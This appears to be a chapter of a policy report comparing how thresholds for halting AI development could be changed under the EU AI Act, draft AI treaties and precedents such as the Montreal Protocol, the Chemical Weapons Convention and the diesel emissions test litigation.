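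## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to amend thresholds

California's lawmakers must pass a new law to change any definition in SB 53. In the EU, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, can change the main threshold in the AI Act. Its change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, blocks it.

Crossing this threshold brings extra duties and closer supervision, but it does not halt development. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

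Article 93, the closest the Act comes to a halt, lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has held its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has to decide on each measure separately, and no score or amount of computing power triggers one automatically.

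These measures also mainly concern models already on the market, since the act excludes the research, testing and development that come before. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, so the boundary is open to argument. Still, nothing in the act requires a company to stop a training run for passing the threshold.

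So far the Commission has mostly asked developers for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 29 August. Some covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

### A capability standard with a compute shortcut

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, into ordinary models and models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in the second group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators judge whether a model has them using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

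The standard is therefore relative. In the halt formula, T would be the level of the best existing models and would rise each time somebody released a better one. That may suit a law that directs supervision to the leading developers. A halt rule with the same wording would stop whoever was in the lead, regardless of how capable the leading model was, and would let a follower reach the same level later, once better models existed.

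Article 51 names no benchmark and no passing score. In practice a different number does most of the work: the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a standard language model, researchers estimate this figure with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a figure that Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* also attributes to Austria's regulator. This is almost four times the EU threshold but well below the 10²⁶ in California's law.

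The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the stricter group. Developers must give notice as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's reason is that companies allocate computing power for large training runs well in advance, so they can forecast the total.

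The Commission has to justify designating a model below 10²⁵. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* gives examples, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. For the models behind AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive, according to Commission guidance. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

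A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, though trade secrets may limit what the list shows.

A count of training operations, like the old MTOPS rating for computers, involves no tasks that could leak and no harness, but somebody has to decide which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 0.8 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data with an older model. The presumption applies if both amounts count, because the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵, but the model is below the threshold if only the training run counts. The counting method is therefore part of the version *v*, and whoever sets it can change which models are above the threshold without changing the figure of 10²⁵ in the law.

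Article 53(5) of the act lets the Commission define such methods by adopting rules on measurement and calculation, so that developers' technical documentation is comparable. These rules cover documentation, not classification, but a developer that has to report its training operations by one method would find it hard to defend a different total when the Commission asks whether its model passed 10²⁵.

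### What Article 51(3) allows

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the article's thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators in light of technological developments, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Delegated acts let the Commission change or add to non-essential parts of an EU law.

"Shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission itself decides when a change has become necessary, and the sentence sets no deadline. By contrast, a clause that EU legislators added to the same act in July 2026 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on high-risk systems by 2 August 2027, so anyone could see if it missed that date. A government that sued the Commission for failing to update the compute threshold would first have to persuade a court that an update was necessary.

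The phrase "state of the art" also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The sentence's two examples of relevant developments, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes operations cheaper, so more developers pass 10²⁵ with models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

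Suppose that every year the largest training runs grow fourfold and the operations needed for a given capability halve. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would rise 64-fold to 6.4 × 10²⁶ if it were adjusted to match the largest runs, but fall to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁴, if it were adjusted to match a constant capability. The Commission could defend either figure as reflecting the state of the art, although one is 512 times the other. The relative definition of high-impact capabilities supports the higher figure, whereas a halt rule meant to stop a particular danger would need the lower one.

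The Commission may "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, which is a narrower power. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, distinguished the two in *Parliament v Commission* (2016), a case about infrastructure funding. A power to amend allows the Commission to change or delete non-essential text that the legislature wrote, while a power to supplement only allows it to fill in details that the legislature left open.

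The Act's text does not settle whether the Commission could remove a benchmark. The legislature put none into Article 51, so the question would arise only for benchmarks the Commission had added itself. If the Commission adopted one in 2027 and a review in 2028 found errors in a third of its questions, as happened with FrontierMath, a strict reading of "supplement" would let the Commission add a better benchmark but not remove the faulty one. On a looser reading, a body that may adopt a supplementary measure may also repeal it. The looser reading is more practical because it would let the Commission correct its mistakes.

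If the strict reading were correct, the effect of adding benchmarks would depend on how they combine. Each addition can only bring more models under the rule if a high score on any one benchmark is enough, and can only exempt models if a high score on all of them is required. A halt trigger whose maintainers could add tests but never remove them would therefore halt development earlier if any one test were enough and later if all were required, whatever the quality of the new tests.

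The 2016 judgment also affects how easy a change is to notice. The Court required the Commission to supplement a law in a separate act, without inserting new text into the law itself. New benchmarks would therefore appear in a separate document, while a new compute threshold would appear in Article 51. The EU would publish both, but a reader who checked only the law could miss the new benchmarks.

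### How a change becomes law

The procedure comes from Article 97 of the act and Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission must first consult experts nominated by the member states, but it does not need their agreement. After adopting the delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.

Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the change. If neither objects, the change takes effect when the period ends, or earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object. Under the treaty, Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against an objection. The Council needs a qualified majority to object.

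Neither institution can rewrite the proposal. If the Commission combined a sensible correction with a much higher threshold in one delegated act, Parliament would have to accept both or reject both. Parliament is still in a stronger position than the US Congress was under the export act, where Congress had to pass a new law to stop a new notice level. The EU procedure also provides most of what Wecht found missing in *Protz*, since a public body makes the change and elected politicians can refuse it.

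Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but earlier delegated acts stay in force. To reverse a change it had let through, Parliament would need new legislation, which normally only the Commission can propose.

The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends, by about the start of May 2029.

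In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also known as Regulation 2026/1744, amended many parts of the AI Act and replaced three paragraphs of Article 97. The new paragraphs add two other delegated powers, with five-year terms that began on 27 July 2026. For the Commission's power to amend the compute threshold under Article 51(3), they keep the same term, objection period and right to revoke as the earlier version of the EU AI Act's *Article 97*. The wording of Article 51 did not change.

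Some of the Commission's choices never go through this procedure.

| Decision by the Commission | Can Parliament or the Council block it? |
|---|---|
| Change the 10²⁵ threshold | Yes |
| Add benchmarks or indicators | Yes |
| Update the criteria in Annex XIII | Yes |
| Set methods for measuring training operations in documentation | Yes |
| Designate one model, or accept that one poses no systemic risk | No |
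| Leave the threshold as it is | No |

At the recent rate, time horizons roughly triple during a six-month objection period, and Article 97 has no faster track for emergencies. The Commission can make up for this delay by individually designating a dangerous model that is below the threshold. It can also release a model from the stricter duties by accepting the developer's arguments, but the act allows this only in exceptional cases.

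### What the legislature may not delegate

Article 290 limits delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law, so the legislature must decide the essential ones itself. It cannot avoid this by labelling an element non-essential, because the Court of Justice applies its own test. Under that test, choices that require a political balance between conflicting interests are essential.

The 10²⁵ figure probably passes that test. The legislature itself decided that the most capable models need extra supervision and set out what their developers must do. The figure is only a first indication of which models those are, and developers can contest a model's classification.

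A number that stops development would be harder to defend as non-essential. A halt may cost companies billions in revenue, and one that comes too late may expose the public to danger, so where to set the threshold is almost the entire political question. If the EU passed a halt rule, a court might allow the Commission to correct faulty test questions or convert scores to a new version of the test, but not to decide how capable a model may become. The EU would then have to separate maintaining the test from changing the threshold, but the earlier examples showed that maintenance can also move the threshold.

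### The 2026 dispute over an ageing number

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that the compute threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

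A review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note from February summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Energy reporting and the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether this ruled them out for the year. The Commission also had advice to draw on, including *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study that Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote for its research centre.

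Nobody seems to know exactly how many models the threshold covers. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gives a count of 12 for April 2026, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts the count above 30 a month later. Both articles attribute their figures to Epoch AI, but Tech Jack Solutions labels the evidence for the second figure weak. An increase of more than 18 large models in a month is implausible, so the two counts probably cover different sets of models. Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of operations used in training, so any outside count relies on estimates.

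Supporters of a higher threshold can argue that supervisors should spend their time on the strongest models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies that develop those models. She was talking about enforcement, not the threshold in Article 51, but that focus is harder to keep when more models are covered.

Critics of compute thresholds worry about the models they miss. Digital Magazin points out that an efficient model trained with fewer operations could be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above the line. Raising the threshold would miss more of these efficient models, while lowering it would cover many more harmless ones. Giving benchmarks more weight would address the objection, but the Commission would have to deal with contamination, scoring errors and harnesses.

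One argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that companies plan large training runs long in advance. A developer that had designed a model to stay just below 10²⁵ would have reason to complain if the Commission halved the threshold during training. Bertuzzi presents the dispute as a test of how an adaptable rule fits with legal predictability.

Parliament and the Council could have changed the figure themselves in the Omnibus, which they approved in June, more than two months after Bertuzzi's article, but they did not. They may simply have wanted a quick bill about other problems. In October Virkkunen defended the act's ability to keep up with the technology but did not announce a new threshold. According to Arab48, she cited the scientific panel and the Commission's guidance to companies on evaluating their models.

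Even if the number stays the same, the rule will cover different models as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, as with California's 10²⁶. In California the legislature is responsible for the delay in updating the number, whereas in the EU the Commission can let these changes continue for years without consulting an expert or giving Parliament anything to object to.

The Commission's power to amend the thresholds is visible, but its authority is partly hidden because a decision not to amend them leaves no document. Drafters of a halt rule could require the responsible body to publish a reasoned decision every six months, even if it decides to change nothing, so that Parliament or a court has something to review.

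### Diesel cars: when does a new test change the limit?

Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to change a threshold. EU courts have faced a harder case, involving diesel cars, in which the Commission could write the test but not change the limit.

A 2007 law of the European Parliament and the Council limited nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard. Manufacturers showed in laboratory tests that their cars complied, but many of those cars emitted several times the limit on the road. The Commission, which had the power to set test procedures, added a road test with portable instruments. In 2016 it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the limit in that test at first and 1.5 times later (168 and then 120 milligrams per kilometre), while the limit in the law remained 80 milligrams.

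In the halt formula, the Commission had replaced *v* with a more realistic version and multiplied T by 2.1. It argued that the multipliers allowed for the less accurate portable instruments and the variability of real driving, and gave manufacturers time to adapt.

Whether this loosened the rule depends on how the law's figure of 80 milligrams is read. As a limit on laboratory emissions, it became stricter, because a car that emits 80 in the laboratory and 400 on the road passed the old test but fails the new one, even at 168. But if the figure was meant to limit what cars emit in cities, the Commission has doubled it, and a car that emits 150 on the road passes despite emitting almost twice the original limit.

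Paris, Brussels and Madrid took the second view and sued. In December 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed in case T-339/16. It held that the limit was an essential element of the 2007 law, that it also applied to the road test, and that the Commission had changed it without the power to do so. The court reasoned that even if technical problems justified some adjustment, multipliers this large made it impossible to tell whether a car met the Euro 6 limit. It annulled the multipliers but left them in force for a time so that the EU could replace them.

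Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the ruling aside in case C-177/19 P because the cities lacked standing to bring the case. A city can challenge an EU regulation of this kind only if the regulation directly concerns it. The cities had argued that the new rules limited their power to keep polluting cars off their streets. The Court disagreed and dismissed their case without deciding whether the multipliers had unlawfully changed the limit.

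The General Court's reasoning therefore has no binding force, although no higher court has rejected it. Two questions remain undecided: whether a body that may only design a test can adjust the limit to fit a new test, and how large an allowance for measurement error can become before it amounts to a new limit. If portable instruments can read 30% too high, a car that really emits 80 milligrams may show 104. An allowance up to 104 protects that car from a false result, but the remaining 64 milligrams, up to 168, permit real pollution.

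The Commission's powers in the case also differed from those it has under the AI Act. It had set the multipliers under implementing powers, through a procedure older than delegated acts, and had no authority to amend the 80-milligram limit. If it raised the compute threshold to 10²⁶ by a delegated act, no one could object that it lacked the power to change the number. The General Court's argument would be more relevant if the Commission left the threshold at 10²⁵ but adopted a counting method that ignored half of a typical developer's operations.

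The same argument could be used against an honest conversion of scores. Suppose a legislature sets a halt at 60% and allows a regulator to maintain the test but not to change the threshold. A better harness then raises every model's score, and a model that used to reach 60% now reaches 75%. If the regulator converts the threshold to 75%, development still halts at the same level of ability, but a court could find that the regulator had no power to make the change. If the regulator leaves the threshold at 60%, it stays within its powers, but development halts earlier than the legislature intended. Drafters can avoid this problem by expressly allowing the regulator to convert the threshold and specifying the method it must use.

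If the Commission tightened a rule to cover one company's model, that company would have a good chance of establishing standing to sue by showing that the change directly concerned it. The people a looser rule puts at risk are spread across a continent, and even three capital cities could not get their case decided. Member states, Parliament and the Council can sue without meeting this test, but Parliament narrowly declined to veto the multipliers in February 2016. A halt rule with the same standing requirements would face more lawsuits against an early halt than against a late one. Its drafters could name a public body whose task is to challenge any revision that postpones the halt.

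## Draft AI treaties: who may change the threshold between states

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold because the EU's member states have already accepted EU law as binding. The United States and China share no legislature or court, so a treaty that limits AI has to specify which governments may change the limit and which may refuse a change. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Governments have faced the same problem in treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons.

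### A ban measured in training operations

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs above 10²² operations would need monitoring and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

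This ban would apply to models well below the frontier. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 38 times the permitted maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded that maximum by mid-2025. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Treaty drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do. They use compute as a stand-in because they want to stop before a dangerous model exists, and nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A halt based on a test score comes later, since evaluators can only test a model after it has been trained.

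The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar cap in 1974, when they limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Unlike a limit in kilotons, a compute limit becomes looser over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to stop models at the same capability. The draft bans research into more efficient training, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress anyway, so the thresholds have to be adjustable.

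Capability tests would still matter in two ways. First, a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could test models trained within the limits to judge whether the thresholds need to change, using methods it would choose and could update. Second, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could order a pause in one training run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. The draft does not tie this order to any test suite, score or time limit. In the halt formula, the agency would choose both *v* and T in each case, and it would not have to write either down.

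Other governments would see little of the evidence. They might learn which tests the body runs and receive a summary of the results, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the details as secret by default. The body's Director-General could release the details if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

### One veto for raising and lowering the limit

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the technical body. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could block a change to a threshold.

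The draft is less clear about what happens if a government does not respond. One article has the technical body propose changes, while another lets it make changes that can be vetoed, and neither sets a deadline. A government that does not respond would block a change if the council has to approve it, but would allow the change if it stands until someone vetoes it.

The Director-General could also change a threshold alone, with immediate effect, if the change were time-sensitive and inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. The text does not settle whether a member could veto the change during those thirty days, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed.

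The draft formally treats raising and lowering a threshold alike. The consensus rule protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also lets a single country that wants more freedom refuse a stricter limit as algorithms improve. The Director-General would probably use the emergency power to lower limits, but the wording also allows a temporary increase, for instance on the grounds that members were falling dangerously behind a country outside the agreement.

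On a plain reading, the veto also covers pause orders. If the technical body paused an American training run because of alarming results, the United States could veto the pause. China's inspector could have refused to approve the run before it began, but the draft gives inspectors no express power to withdraw approval later.

The technical body could also change what the ban covers without changing the threshold. It could exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as those involving medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit. It would keep a list of permitted training techniques, and adding a more efficient technique would let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Council members could veto such a decision, but they would first have to notice its effect.

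An earlier version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives individual countries much less power. Its Article III creates a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six could change the threshold for every party, even if the United States and China both objected.

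Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a two-thirds majority to exempt one kind of activity, such as self-driving vehicles, but only a simple majority to raise the threshold for everyone. States that could not get enough votes for an exemption could ask for a higher threshold instead.

Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security. They are unlikely to let a majority outvote them, especially since leaving would be difficult. Under the November 2025 draft, a country that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, other countries may respond with cyberattacks or military strikes.

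### Audits by national safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would leave the threshold to technical experts. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Models above the threshold would undergo audits during development, at intervals the institutes approved. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused.

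The institutes would therefore choose the tests, update them and decide which risks are unacceptable. The mutual auditor in Coordinated Pausing would have similar powers but would be a single organisation, whereas the treaty relies on a network of national institutes. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for these institutes. If the British institute considered an American model too dangerous and the American institute did not, the treaty would not settle whether the United States had to stop the work.

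Institutes may also have to accept each other's findings without being able to check them. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and Scholefield and colleagues report a warning that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own country. A government that did not want to halt its leading company would then be funding the institute that tests that company's models. China had no official institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

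Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. That is a good reason to let the institutes update their tests freely, but it also means that two honest institutes could easily disagree. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators design tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Governments that agreed on such a test before anyone ran it would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

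The compute threshold would be hard to negotiate. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires a review conference at least once a year, whereas Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

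### A limit expressed as breakout time

A proposal published online shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026 would define the limit as a "breakout time". The idea comes from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted model to a dangerous one. The minimum would be two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

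This approach addresses a risk that a test score may not reflect. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so the last steps towards a dangerous model may be the fastest. Even a harmless model could therefore leave inspectors too little time to catch a team that broke the rules. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause might also lower the permitted level and order companies to destroy a model it had previously allowed.

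Nobody can measure a breakout time by testing a model. Suppose danger begins once time horizons are 256 times as long as those of the best permitted model, or eight doublings. The estimated breakout time then depends on a few assumptions.

| Assumptions | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 2.4 years |
| It doubles every 131 days | 2.9 years |
| It doubles every 3.6 months, but a secret team works at half that speed | 4.8 years |
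| It doubles every 3.6 months, but danger begins two doublings earlier | 1.8 years |

If the treaty required two years, only the last estimate would imply a stricter limit. If it required three, all but the third would. A team with fewer chips makes slower progress, so a treaty that allowed fewer chips could allow a more capable model.

Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium, and each kilogram takes about the same work to enrich. According to the AI proposal, its estimates would be much less certain, so it aims for three years, partly to ensure that the true figure is at least one. It does not specify who would make the estimates or how governments would settle disagreements about them. Whoever made them would have hidden authority, because the results would depend on assumptions such as how fast a secret team could work.

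### The Montreal Protocol: binding changes without ratification

*Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, notes that many scholars think such agreements need to be adaptable because scientific knowledge advances quickly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows "adjustments" that need no ratification and bind all parties, including those that voted against them.

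The limits apply to a total weighted by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much damage a tonne of the chemical does. Under a limit of 100 weighted tonnes, a country could produce 2,000 tonnes of a chemical with a potential of 0.05. If the parties reduced that potential to 0.04, the country could produce 2,500 tonnes under the same limit. The potentials are therefore part of the version *v*, and changing them can loosen or tighten the rule.

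The protocol guards against this by requiring the same procedure for changes to the potentials and the limits. Under Article 2(9), as published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties first seek consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. That majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest consumers. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

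Decisions under the Montreal Protocol normally take effect six months after official notice, according to the treaty text quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in December 1995 the parties tightened the limit on HCFCs, which had replaced more harmful chemicals, by cutting one of its figures from 3.1 to 2.8. The changes took effect on 5 August 1996, almost eight months after the decision, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* shows that adjustments from November 1992 took effect the following September.

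This procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding another requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. Under an AI treaty with the same rules, governments could update a cybersecurity test by a vote, but they would need new ratifications to limit an ability the treaty did not list.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: approval by silence

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and lists the chemicals it controls in an annex. Under Article XV, the head of the convention's agency has 60 days to assess a proposed change, and the agency's executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the executive council recommends the change, the change is approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of the approval. The European Parliament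 and the Council of the EU can similarly stop the European Commission's delegated acts, but under the convention a single government can object.

An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The convention's lists first changed in November 2019, when the conference added the nerve agents known as Novichoks. The conference had to decide, so the change must not have been approved by silence. The additions took effect in June 2020.

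Only the lists of chemicals and the technical or administrative parts of the annexes can change in this way. The nuclear test-ban treaty has a similar procedure. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, its executive council must examine whether a proposal really is technical. An AI treaty's council would have to do the same for every new test suite.

Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty also treats a change as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days, but it applies this rule to amendments of the treaty itself. It doesn't provide for a later vote by a conference, so a single rejection would block the amendment. Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could also adopt the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes.

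### Replacing a saturated suite

Suppose an AI treaty with thirty parties halts training once a model scores 95% on a named test suite. Models have reached the suite's ceiling, but scoring errors keep that ceiling below 90%, so no model can trigger the halt. The treaty's technical staff propose a corrected suite, on which the equivalent threshold is 60%. Country A's best model scores 57% on the new suite, and country B's scores 45%. Country A plans to finish a stronger model in six months, so it wants to keep the old suite, while country B wants to adopt the new one immediately.

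| Procedure | Can A block the new suite alone? | Who can speed up the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | No | The meeting of the parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No, but it can force a conference decision | The executive council |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes, if it is on the Executive Council | The technical body |

Under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, the new suite would normally take effect too late for A's next model, which A could train under the old suite. The parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the decision usually takes effect six months after they are officially notified of it. They can set an earlier date for the decision to take effect, but they cannot skip the notice before the meeting. If all thirty parties vote, A needs ten allies to prevent a two-thirds majority. If the parties also vote in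 two groups and A is one of ten industrial countries, four allies in that group are enough, because the other five votes are not a majority of ten.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, A can object by itself. Without an objection, the process takes 360 days if everyone uses the full time allowed (90 + 90 + 180). With an objection, it can take about two years if the conference meets annually. Objecting gains A up to a year, during which time horizons would grow about tenfold at the recent rate. The council can shorten the process by making its recommendation early and proposing an earlier start date. The old suite applies until the change takes effect.

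MIRI's draft has no fixed test score that triggers a halt. The technical body could immediately adopt the corrected suite for its own reviews, and if the results were alarming, the Director-General could lower the compute threshold and block A's next training run. After thirty days, A could restore the old threshold by withholding its approval, and it could also veto the new suite, but only if it were on the council.

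Majority voting would not help B in a treaty between two countries, since a two-thirds majority would require both. A and B would have to agree in advance on which tests apply during a dispute. They could, for example, let either the old or the new test suite trigger a halt from the day the technical staff publish the new one. A would then gain nothing by delaying the decision. But B might press the staff to adopt tests that A's models happen to do well on, and A would have to stop before anyone had checked whether those tests measure a real danger. Ending the interim rule after 90 days would limit the damage from a bad suite.
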